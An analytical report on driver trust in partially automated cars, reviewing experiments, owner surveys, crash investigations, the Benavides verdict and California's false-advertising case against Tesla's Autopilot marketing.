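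Matthias Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that with experience, both misinformed groups' beliefs moved towards those of the correctly informed group. But people who had read an idealised description of the system trusted it less after each drive, and their trust did not recover. The correctly informed group experienced the same failures but trusted the system more after each drive. Trust also rose in the group that had read an over-cautious description, though it started lower.

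The drivers also had a visual task to do at the wheel. Beggiato and Krems reasoned that people who expected trouble would spend less time on the task. Correctly informed drivers cut back when they reached a situation the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description cut back only after the system had failed once in such a situation. That first failure was harmless in the simulator but could cause a crash on a real road.

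The thesis concludes that more information about problems is better in the long run, because even excessive warnings lowered trust only at first. This seems too strong as general advice. Adaptive cruise control has a fairly short list of weaknesses, and DeGuzman and Donmez found little benefit in teaching people the longer list for lane-keeping and cruise control together. The group warned about invented problems also stopped looking out for them as early as the second drive, so the effect of a warning may fade quickly if drivers never encounter the problem.

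### Why the road teaches less than the simulator

*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), which Walker and colleagues use as their example, followed 15 drivers through ten drives each on real roads. Trust settled at a fairly high level after the fifth drive, when each person had covered 185 km in about three and a half hours.

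Learning and trust both followed the power law of learning, under which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional gain. If a driver needed 100 seconds to set up the system on her first drive and 81 on her second, she would need about 66 on her fourth and 53 on her eighth. The second drive would save her 19 seconds, more than the 13 she would save from the fifth to the eighth drive combined. The thesis therefore recommends explaining the system to drivers at the start, when they learn most.

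Drivers also tended to forget the limits they hadn't encountered, although all of them had read about those limits in the manual. The same thing had happened in the simulator. Forgetting made people's beliefs more accurate in the simulator, where the experimenters had invented the problems, but less accurate on the road, where the manual was right. Drivers couldn't tell the two cases apart because in both, someone had warned them about a problem that then didn't happen.

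Driving in the simulator corrected the beliefs that people had formed from the idealised description because the experimenters had put failures into the route. A real commute has no planned failures, so a driver who starts out overestimating her car may never see evidence that she is wrong. Even a driver who starts with an accurate understanding gradually forgets the parts that her commute never tests.

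Beggiato and colleagues recommend that cars remind drivers of the system's limits from time to time, perhaps on the dashboard display, but they didn't test such reminders. A driver who has never run into one of these limits might dismiss a reminder as she dismissed the manual, so including a real case in which the system failed would probably help.

### How rarely a driver meets a failure

Suppose a system fails on average once in N miles, and the failures are independent of one another. The chance of a failure in any given mile is 1/N, so the chance of driving m miles without one is

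(1 − 1/N)^m ≈ e^(−m/N)

If a system fails on average once every 10,000 miles, a driver has about a 90 per cent chance (e^(−0.1)) of covering 1,000 miles without a failure. The table gives the share of drivers who would have seen no failure after various distances.

| Average miles between failures | After 100 miles | After 1,000 miles | After 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | Almost none | Almost none |
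| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | Almost none |
| 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A driver with a poor system learns its failings within weeks. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes a user of an early version of Tesla's FSD who found it very easy to take over, because holding the wheel when the car jerked it was enough to switch the system off. After this happens several times, a driver knows without reading a manual that the car makes mistakes. As engineers fix the common failures, drivers have fewer chances to learn this, but they still have to catch the failures that remain.

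As with fatal crashes in a fleet, a short record without failures is weak evidence that a system is reliable. If a system failed once every 333 miles on average, about 5 per cent of drivers would still get through 1,000 miles without a failure. After 1,000 clean miles, a driver can therefore rule out with 95 per cent confidence only failure rates worse than about one in 333 miles. The system could still fail every 400 miles on average, which would make it very dangerous to leave unwatched.

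In the road study, drivers' trust settled after 185 km (115 miles). Driving that far without a failure would rule out only failures that happen more often than once every 38 miles. The drivers had also read the manual, which gave them other grounds for trusting the system, but they could not have learned much about rare failures from their own driving.

Failures that depend on the weather are even harder to learn about. Suppose a system fails on average once in 100 miles of heavy rain and never otherwise, and one mile in 50 is in heavy rain. A driver who covers 1,000 miles does 20 of them in heavy rain, so she has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If she sees none, she may well describe the car as good in all weathers.

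Real failures are also less evenly spread than the formula assumes. Suppose one driver in ten has a bend on her commute that causes a failure every 1,000 miles, and the other nine have no such bend. The average is still one failure in 10,000 miles. But after 10,000 miles, 90 per cent of drivers will have seen none, compared with 37 per cent if all of them faced the same risk. The few who have the bend learn about it quickly, while everyone else's experience suggests that the problem doesn't exist. Companies can see both groups because they collect data from whole fleets.

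Drivers can learn from a failure only if they notice it. Walker and colleagues point out that doing something else at the wheel can get in the way of calibrating trust, because people stop observing what the car does. A Level 3 driver watching a film may miss a wobble that would have made her more careful. Intervening early has a similar effect. A driver who always takes over before a roundabout never finds out whether the car could have handled it, so she may go on trusting it too little there.

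Walker and colleagues cite earlier research in which using a system helped people draw more reliable conclusions about both familiar situations and ones they hadn't yet met. A driver who sees the car lose faint lane lines on one road can reasonably expect trouble on another road with worn paint, but she is much less likely to work out from this that the car won't stop for a parked lorry.

### Attentive drivers who waited for the car to act

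A driver may look straight at a hazard and still rely on the car to avoid it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a Swedish test track for half an hour. The automated car followed another car at up to 70 km/h until the lead car swerved out of the lane, revealing an inflatable car or a bag of rubbish about three seconds ahead.

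The test car braked by itself for the first 30 people. For the other 76, it neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of them (28 per cent) hit the object. Sixteen of the 76 had read instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise. The other 60 had received detailed training that covered the system's inability to detect objects on the road. All 76 also got reminders if they looked away too much.

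Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the videos of these 76 drivers. All but one had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never touched the steering wheel. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel didn't reduce crashes. Among the 60 with the detailed training, nine of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't have to.

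Of the drivers who crashed, 95 per cent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Forty-six of the 76 drivers reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, and all 21 crashes were in this group. High-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before they reached the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h.

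Drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their ratings, as Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge. A driver who has just hit a bag of rubbish might say she trusted the car because that is a better excuse than freezing. But it would be odd for drivers who distrusted the car to steer late, and the video shows the delay regardless of what they said afterwards. It seems likely that many drivers were giving the car a chance to respond.

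It is less clear whether the smooth half hour created this expectation. Some drivers said they trusted the car because it had driven well until then. But no group met the obstacle in the first minute, so the experiment can't separate what people learned on the track from what they already believed about modern cars. The participants were also Volvo employees in a Volvo, researchers were on board, and the obstacles were soft. A few participants thought a collision probably wouldn't have been dangerous, and drivers on a public road would have more reason to brake.

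Halfway through the experimental drive, the 16 people with written instructions felt the car drift into the next lane, and six of them didn't correct it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag of rubbish. The drift evidently hadn't taught all of them that the car might also fail to avoid an obstacle. The five may have treated the drift as a separate fault, or the smooth driving that followed may have restored their trust.

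### How trust falls and recovers

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tracked how trust recovers over three drives in a simulated Level 3 car. Each drive lasted about 15 minutes, and the 40 participants could watch YouTube on a tablet. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 at eight points in each drive. On the third drive, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds, near the beginning for half the drivers and near the end for the rest.

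The first swerve reduced drivers' trust by 31 per cent when it came early and 35 per cent when it came late, a difference that was not significant. Among drivers who experienced the failures early, trust was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended and recovered fully during the drive. They also watched the road more when the car swerved, but soon went back to their videos.

Ebinger and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, because trust followed the car's performance down and up again. They worry that drivers miss out on the benefits of automation while their trust recovers, and suggest helping them to readjust. But the recovery looks too quick. A sensible passenger would want to know why the car had swerved before going back to watching a film. The car had swerved twice in a drive of 33 km, and even if it went on failing at that rate, it would have about a 25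 per cent chance of covering the last 23 km without another swerve.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how slowly trust should recover when failures are rare. Suppose a driver thinks it equally likely that her car fails, on average, once in 10,000 miles or once in 100,000. After 1,000 clean miles, her confidence that she has the better system should rise from 50 per cent to only 52. If the car fails once in those 1,000 miles, her confidence should fall to about 10 per cent, and she would then need about 25,000 more clean miles to return to 50. A large fall in trust after one failure is therefore reasonable, but a full recovery within minutes usually isn't, unless she has learned that someone has fixed the cause.

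Drivers respond better to risks they can see. Ebinger and colleagues added heavy rain, poor visibility and slight swerves to participants' second drive, and told them that half their payment depended on how they drove. Average trust was 3.8, compared with 5.7 on the easy first drive. Participants took control an average of 3.3 times instead of 1.3, and spent 27 per cent of the time looking at the video instead of 42 per cent. Encouragingly, they adjusted without being told about the system's limits. But the researchers made these changes together, so rain alone may have had much less effect than rain combined with swerving.

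A warning about the swerves might have reduced the loss of trust. In both the 2013 simulator study and Kraus's experiment, drivers who knew about a problem beforehand didn't lose trust when it occurred.

A general trust rating may be a poor predictor of how a driver will react in an emergency. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested 26 people, some of whom already used the system. Drivers' mental models affected how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not. This seems to conflict with the Swedish results, possibly because the Swedish drivers rated their trust in the car to handle one particular obstacle, which is close to rating what they expected it to do.

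### Six months of ownership

Most of these experiments lasted hours, while people own cars for years. For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers* (2022), Carney and colleagues followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control and tested their knowledge six times over six months.

On average, the owners came to understand the system better, mostly because they learned more about its limits, whereas the 15 drivers in the road study tended to forget limits. The owners drove wherever they liked, so they probably met more kinds of situations than people who repeated one route. Answering questions about the same system six times may also have helped by giving them periodic reminders, which ordinary owners don't get.

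The average also obscures differences between owners. Those who knew a lot at the start knew more at the end, but those who knew little did not improve, and some did worse on the last test than on the first. The researchers were most worried that some low-knowledge owners were highly confident. A driver who is sure she understands the system has little reason to look up why it did something odd. However, the 39 people were split into four groups by knowledge and confidence, so each group must have been small.

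After six months, the owners still knew less than a well-trained group in an earlier study, but more than a barely trained one. That study appears to be one also done for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, in which the well-trained group scored 93 per cent on a knowledge test and the barely trained group 66 per cent. The owners' test scores did not predict who handled difficult situations in a simulator, perhaps because the pandemic had reduced the number of participants.

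There seems to be no comparable study of people who own the Level 2 systems now on sale, which control both steering and speed and in some cases handle junctions. The Iowa commuters who used Autopilot in 2025 had it for only a working week. About 28 per cent of newly registered vehicles worldwide had a Level 2 system in 2024, according to *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, so researchers could easily find owners to follow.

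### When an update changes the car

A driver on the road learns only about the software version she is using at the time. Suppose she has driven 20,000 miles without a failure, and an update then makes failures ten times as common, from one in 10,000 miles to one in 1,000. She has a 37 per cent chance of driving another 1,000 miles without a failure. She would then count 21,000 miles without a failure, but only the last 1,000 are evidence about the current version.

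Frequent software updates limit how much a driver can learn from experience. If she drives 1,000 miles a month and the company replaces the software every two months, she never has more than 2,000 miles with one version. Even 2,000 miles without a failure would rule out only failure rates worse than about one in 667 miles. Her experience with earlier versions is still useful if they are similar to the current one, but she usually can't judge how similar they are.

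Drivers can't assume that every new software version is at least as good as the last. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that performance had sometimes worsened as well as improved. A driver who doesn't notice an improvement will just take over more often than she needs to, but she may discover a deterioration only in an emergency.

What a car learns about its driver can also become outdated. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) reviews research on cars that talk with drivers and remember them between trips. Such a car might give its owner less warning on a road where she is usually relaxed. Feng argues that after an update changes how the car drives, a profile that worked well on familiar trips may mislead both the car and the driver. Feng recommends long-term studies that include changes in the car's abilities and measure whether drivers recognise the new limits.

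A simple experiment could test whether drivers adjust their trust when told that the software has changed. Ebinger and colleagues told their participants that each drive used a different version of the system, to keep the drives separate in people's minds. Researchers could tell half the drivers the same thing and the other half that nothing had changed, then make the car slightly worse for everyone. If both groups still trusted it equally, a notice reading only "new software installed" would be of little use.

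### When good conversation suggests good driving

Trust can also spread from one part of a car to another. After a dry trip, the AutonoDrive drivers became more confident in the system's ability to handle heavy rain, apparently because they had formed a good impression of the system in general. A voice assistant gives drivers many more chances to form such an impression, since they may talk to it several times on every trip. Even if it is excellent at finding restaurants, that is no evidence that the car can detect a pedestrian in fog.

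Feng suggests that researchers investigate whether a car's fluent speech makes drivers trust its driving more, but does not claim that it does. There is reason to suspect this effect, because a driver who hears one voice suggest a route, explain why the car slowed down and ask her to take over may well think of it as a single competent driver, although separate software may be doing each job. Distrust could also spread, so that a wrong turn in the navigation makes her doubt braking that works well.

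Conversation might also restore trust that isn't warranted. Feng notes that a successful exchange after a driving failure could make people accept the system again before its driving has improved. Suppose the car brakes late for a cyclist, then apologises and gives a plausible reason. The driver has learned that the car can produce an explanation, but she still doesn't know whether it will brake in time for the next cyclist, and a wrong explanation might reassure her as much as a right one.

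Feng suggests testing how far trust spreads between a car's assistant and its driving by varying the quality of the advice and the driving separately, while presenting both in a similar way. Some drivers would get a helpful assistant in a car that drives badly, and others a poor assistant in a car that drives well. Feng would judge the result mainly by what drivers hand over to the car and how closely they monitor it, since a driver can rate an assistant highly and still watch the road.

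## From mistaken beliefs to misuse and crashes

Critics of misleading marketing usually have this chain of causes in mind: a company oversells its system, drivers come to believe the car can do more than it can, they stop watching the road, and some of them crash. Experiments support parts of this chain, but the researchers chose what participants heard and watched them only briefly. Owner surveys and crash investigations cover ordinary use, but neither follows one driver from an advertisement to a collision.

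### Owners who treat the car as self-driving

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, roughly 200 for each.

| System | Comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving | Driver's hands | If the driver steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise (Cadillac) | 53% | May stay off the wheel for long periods | Lane centring pauses |
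| Autopilot (Tesla) | 42% | Must stay on the wheel | Lane centring switches off |
| ProPILOT Assist (Nissan and Infiniti) | 12% | Must stay on the wheel | Lane centring stays on |

In all three groups, owners said they were more likely to do things like eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted.

Names don't seem to be the main cause, because Super Cruise came first, ahead of Autopilot. In Teoh's telephone survey, the name "Autopilot" made the public most willing to let go of the wheel, whereas "Super Cruise" sounds like a better cruise control. ProPILOT Assist came last, far behind the other two, even though its name contains "pilot". With about 200 owners in each group, the gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot is only just larger than chance would normally produce, but the gap between those two and ProPILOT Assist is far too large to be chance.

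Hands-free design probably explains some of the Super Cruise figure. Driving for hours with her hands in her lap gives an owner more reason than a product name does to feel that the car drives itself. But Autopilot required hands on the wheel, and 42 per cent of its users still felt the same way. IIHS also points to Cadillac television commercials in which Super Cruise drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song. The effects of design and advertising are hard to separate here, because the commercials depended on the hands-free design.

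Most Super Cruise owners were over 50 and a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, so age is unlikely to explain why both groups were so comfortable. Both groups were mostly men, while ProPILOT Assist owners were about half women, which could explain part of the gap. The survey also left out owners who rarely use these systems, and they may well trust them less.

Owners who were more comfortable treating their car as self-driving also reported doing more things unrelated to driving while at the wheel, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The congressional watchdog GAO similarly reports that drivers who realistically understand driver assistance are more likely to use it as intended. Both findings fit the idea that mistaken beliefs lead to misuse, but misuse could also lead to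 mistaken beliefs. A driver who has texted at the wheel for months without harm may conclude that the car can cope.

### When design changes behaviour without changing beliefs

A later survey suggests that a car's design can affect what drivers do even when they misunderstand it. Alexandra Mueller questioned 1,260 regular users of partial automation systems from Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Tesla for IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). The Ford and Nissan systems keep helping when the driver steers a little within the lane, and the other two stop, but users of all four tended to think theirs kept helping.

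Mueller then showed the owners videos of their car overtaking a pickup with a trailer. Those whose systems actually share the steering were 40 per cent less likely than the other owners to say they would stay hands-free, and 48 per cent less likely when the pickup was weaving. Both groups mostly held the same belief about steering, so that belief can't explain the difference. Mueller suggests that drivers become reluctant to step in when they have to reactivate the system each time. However, the owners were only responding to videos, and Ford buyers may differ from Tesla buyers in other ways.

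The NTSB cites several studies that recorded people driving their own cars, rather than asking them what they would do. Drivers using Level 2 systems did more with phones and screens than when driving manually, and looked away from the road for longer. Reagan and colleagues (2025), one of these studies, found that a newer system that steered for longer without a break led to considerably more of this behavior than an older system from the same carmaker. In another, Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel received an initial hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph.

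The camera studies are good evidence that drivers pay less attention when the car steers. But cameras can't record what drivers believe, so the studies can't show how many of these drivers overestimated what the car could do.

### What crash investigators learned about drivers' beliefs

The NTSB has investigated several crashes involving Autopilot. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla driver died when his car hit a lorry crossing its path. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Investigators blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". After a similar death in Delray Beach in 2019, the NTSB also blamed Tesla for a design that let the driver disengage from driving. In a 2018 crash in Culver City, California, which injured nobody,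 the driver had used Autopilot in ways Tesla warned against, according to Fortune (2019).

In these reports, the NTSB uses "overreliance" to describe the conduct of drivers who don't monitor an automated system properly or who use it where it isn't meant to work. A driver might do this because he thinks the car will stop for anything, because he is bored, or because he accepts the risk.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB found that the driver's use of Autopilot indicated "a lack of understanding of the system limitations", according to Automotive Fleet. Yet in its 2026 report the NTSB states that unfamiliarity with a system's capabilities was not a factor in any of its Level 2 investigations. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the NTSB now means only that the drivers had used their systems a lot. Drivers with that experience could still have been wrong about what the cars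 could detect.

In 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla off a highway in Mountain View, California, and into a barrier, killing the driver, who already knew about the fault. Days earlier he had caught Autopilot steering the car towards the same area, and he had told relatives that this had happened there several times before, according to Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. A strategy game was active on his phone during the commute. He can't have believed that Autopilot never failed there, but he may have thought he would notice in time again.

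The NTSB's 2026 report covers two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, whose name suggests little about what it does. In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Ford travelling at 75 mph hit a stationary Honda and killed the Honda's driver. The Honda had been in clear view for about 12 seconds. The Ford's driver, who was following directions to a charging station, spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash looking away from the road. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road three times, for a total of one second.

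The NTSB concluded that the driver understood BlueCruise and its limitations and had become complacent. Its reasons were that he had bought the car new, driven it almost 12,000 miles and talked knowledgeably about the system to Ford. This conclusion seems too confident. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles, because it might otherwise brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual doesn't specifically mention this, so an owner could read all of it and still expect the car to slow down for a stopped vehicle. This driver probably knew what he was responsible for, but nobody established whether he knew about this limitation. He declined an NTSB interview and told Ford that he had been paying attention.

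A week later, in Philadelphia, another Ford using BlueCruise killed two people who had stopped on a motorway. The NTSB attributed this crash partly to overreliance, even though it couldn't interview the driver and found no evidence of how well she knew the system. It estimated her blood alcohol at about twice the legal limit. She was driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and was probably looking at a phone. She might well have hit the stopped cars even without automation.

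### NHTSA's review of 956 Autopilot crashes

NHTSA closed its main investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and concludes that the gap led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Investigators had reviewed 956 crashes and kept 467 after setting aside the other 489, mostly because the data were poor, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off.

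| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The Tesla drove into something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane | 145 |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering, apparently by accident | 111 |

The frontal crashes are strong evidence of inattention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 frontal crashes in which investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

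However, the same figures could describe drivers who were watching and waiting for the car to act, as many did on the Swedish test track. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 earlier crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. Where video existed, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 cases with detailed logs, every driver's hands were on the wheel, yet none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Steering-wheel sensors can't detect whether drivers were looking at the road.

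NHTSA's finding about drivers' expectations is less direct. Its investigators compared Autopilot with rival systems, tested the cars and reviewed research on human behaviour. They noted that Autopilot invited confidence because it was easy to switch on and took firm control of the steering, and that its name might do the same. These are sensible reasons to think that drivers expected too much, but NHTSA doesn't report asking the drivers what they had expected. It also doesn't say how often drivers of ordinary cars fail to brake for a hazard they could have seen, so there is no baseline for the 82 per cent.

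The 111 crashes that followed accidental switch-offs suggest a mistaken belief that has little to do with advertising. A driver who nudged the wheel too hard turned off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, sometimes without realising it. NHTSA analysed 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off. Many of the drivers may have thought the car was still steering. A clearer display might have prevented these crashes, but a more modest name for the system probably wouldn't have.

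### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides León, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent at fault for a fatal Model S crash. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

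McGee told the jury that he had believed the car would brake for an obstacle. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame because he had overridden the system by keeping his foot on the accelerator. He could have done so and still believed the car would brake. A driver who doesn't know that pressing the accelerator stops the car from braking may well expect it to protect him while he looks for his phone.

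The driver's testimony is unusually direct evidence of a mistaken belief, though he had killed someone and had an obvious reason to say he trusted the car. Neither the testimony nor the 33 per cent share of legal fault shows where he got the belief, and the 33 per cent doesn't separate Tesla's marketing from the car's design.

Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the $43 million in compensation, which would be about $129 million. They argued that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation.

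Crashes involving Autopilot don't always result from overtrust. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Unless investigators learn why the driver did so, the crash isn't evidence of what the driver believed.

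### The sleeping driver in Fairfield

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, the California Highway Patrol was dealing with a fatal crash on Interstate 80 in Fairfield and had closed several lanes. Its dashcam footage shows a Tesla speeding past flares and cones and into the back of a parked patrol car. Two officers ran clear, and the two inside the car were seriously injured and left hospital the next day, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*.

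The Tesla's driver, a 22-year-old from Sacramento, told officers that he had been asleep while using Full Self-Driving, a statement also reported in *Tesla driver says he was asleep on FSD* (Lambert, 2026). Investigators said he wasn't drunk. The claim that the system was on is the driver's own, and the car's logs would be better evidence.

Even if FSD was on, we can't tell from the crash what he thought the car could do. He might have decided to sleep because he believed FSD could handle the drive, or he might have dozed off while trying to stay awake, as people do in ordinary cars. A misleading name could have contributed if he chose to sleep, but hardly if he dozed off. *Dashcam* (Viviani, 2026) reports that the Highway Patrol hopes the video will warn people who take chances with driver assistance, though it will be less useful to drivers who fall asleep unintentionally.

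### Boredom, deliberate risks and weak monitoring

Drivers' minds also wander during monitoring, whatever they believe about the car. The NTSB treats this as a different problem from deliberate misuse such as texting. Boredom and belief probably both affect how much drivers watch the road. Changing drivers' beliefs made a difference in two simulator experiments: drivers whose introduction raised their trust looked at the road less in Körber's study, and drivers taught about their responsibility made fewer long glances away in DeGuzman's.

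Some drivers knowingly take risks. The Philadelphia driver had received an alert for looking away 26 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB thinks she then held her phone where the car wouldn't detect it. Surveys about drivers' duties would miss people like her, because these drivers would answer correctly.

But a driver can choose to take a risk and still be wrong about its size. Suppose she decides to read a message because she thinks the car makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 miles, when the true figure is once in 10,000. She is knowingly breaking the rules, but she is also acting on a false belief. Better information might change her mind, though it wouldn't stop a driver who already knows the true figure and reads the message anyway.

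Weak monitoring lets bored drivers and risk-takers keep misusing these systems. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate in many places. The drivers in the crashes NHTSA studied had satisfied those checks. Ford's system used a camera, which is better, but it gave a warning only after the driver had looked away for five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the count. A driver could look away 96 per cent of the time without a warning by glancing at the road for 0.2 seconds after every 4.9 seconds of looking away. Just before the San Antonio crash, the system classed the driver as attentive.

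NTSB investigators also ran a test in the same model of Ford with a driver holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The system recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

### Whether reminders work on drivers who trust the car too much

Drivers seem to accept attention reminders. In the 2022 IIHS survey, the vast majority of those who had received them found them helpful. Around 40 per cent of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart. Some had mistaken a brief pause for a lockout, but the figure still suggests that many had ignored warnings or broken the rules repeatedly.

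Reminders can make drivers look up without making them ready to act. A driver who expects the car to brake can obey every reminder and still brake too late. The San Antonio driver received two warnings with a chime, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Both times he looked up for long enough to meet the system's requirement, and after the second he went back to the navigation screen. On the Swedish test track, where drivers also got reminders, nearly all were looking at the obstacle, but 28 per cent still hit it.

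In DeGuzman's simulator study, responsibility training helped even though every driver had a system that monitored attention, so reminders left room for improvement there too. A more direct test would describe the car flatteringly to one group and accurately to another, give both the same reminders, and compare how they respond to a stopped vehicle in their lane.

Stricter monitoring would probably still help. Euro NCAP expects a warning after three seconds of looking away, or after a total of ten seconds within any thirty, and the driver must look at the road for two seconds to reset the count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the ten-second limit, but nobody can say whether he would have reacted differently to a third warning. Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023 also relied on stronger warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation and, on the same day, opened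 another into whether the recall had worked.

### How strong each link is

| Link | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing changes beliefs | Randomised experiments with names and descriptions | Few test real advertisements or last longer than a day |
| Mistaken beliefs reduce attention | Simulator experiments and owner surveys | Experiments are small, and surveys can't show which came first |
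| Using the system reduces attention | Recordings of drivers in their own cars | They don't record beliefs |
| Inattention or late reactions lead to crashes | NHTSA and NTSB investigations | No comparison with manual driving |
| Marketing leads to crashes | Inference from the links above | No study follows the same drivers throughout |

The last link in the chain, from inattention to crashes, has the strongest support. The first link is well supported in experiments but hard to prove for any particular buyer. Tesla used this difficulty to fight a class action over its self-driving claims, arguing that there was no evidence that every buyer in the class had seen the disputed statement, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that the appeals court has since broken up the class. Buyers who never saw the statement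 could still have picked up the same idea from friends or the news.

The harm that marketing does depends largely on how much mistaken beliefs increase inattention. In a hypothetical example, 10 per cent of owners wrongly believe that the car will stop for anything in its path, and flattering advertisements raise this to 40 per cent. Suppose 30 per cent of these believers often look away for too long, compared with 20 per cent of other owners. The advertisements then raise the share of inattentive owners from 21 to 24 per cent. If crashes rise in proportion, they increase by about 14 per cent, but seven out of eight inattentive owners would have been inattentive anyway. If instead half of the believers often look away for too long, the share rises from 23 to 32 per cent and crashes increase by about 39 per cent.

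Carmakers could find out which of these is closer to the truth. Ford already collects data on eyes-off-road warnings from a random sample of its cars. It could ask those owners what they think the car will stop for, and check whether those who are wrong get more warnings.

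## Legal limits on how automation may be marketed

Regulators in California and Britain can act against an advertisement before anybody is hurt, without waiting for a study that links it to crashes. A jury, as in the Benavides case, considers a company's marketing only after the harm has happened.

### The statements California objected to

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the companies that make and sell cars in the state, and it can suspend their licences for misleading advertising. The DMV's *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* (2022) lists advertisements that Tesla ran on at least five dates between May 2021 and July 2022, mainly on its website. The department objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to Tesla's statement that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's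 seat". It also objected to a description of a car that would look up its owner's next appointment, drive the owner there through city streets and motorways, stop at the door to let them out, and park itself.

The department argued that Tesla's labels, such as "Autopilot," were more than brand names because they described a car that would drive autonomously. Tesla's longer descriptions strengthened this case, because a buyer who saw "Full Self-Driving Capability" near a description of a car that parks itself after dropping her off had little reason not to take the name literally.

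Tesla had also published a disclaimer that the current features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The department argued that this contradicted the original claims and didn't correct them. The Washington experiment gives both sides some support, because drivers who received the flattering AutonoDrive materials learned their duty to supervise but still expected too much of the car.

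The accusations against Tesla date from 2022, although the department's press releases give the date as November 2023. The department served the accusation against Tesla's dealer licence on 28 July 2022, under the same case number that appears on the final decision. In November 2023 it filed a further motion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

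### Tesla's defence and the judge's answer

Tesla argued that its statements weren't misleading because it had repeatedly told customers that they must supervise the car. It also argued that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). That reading fits the passage about the appointment, which Tesla wrote in the future tense, but poorly fits its present-tense description of what the system "is designed" to do.

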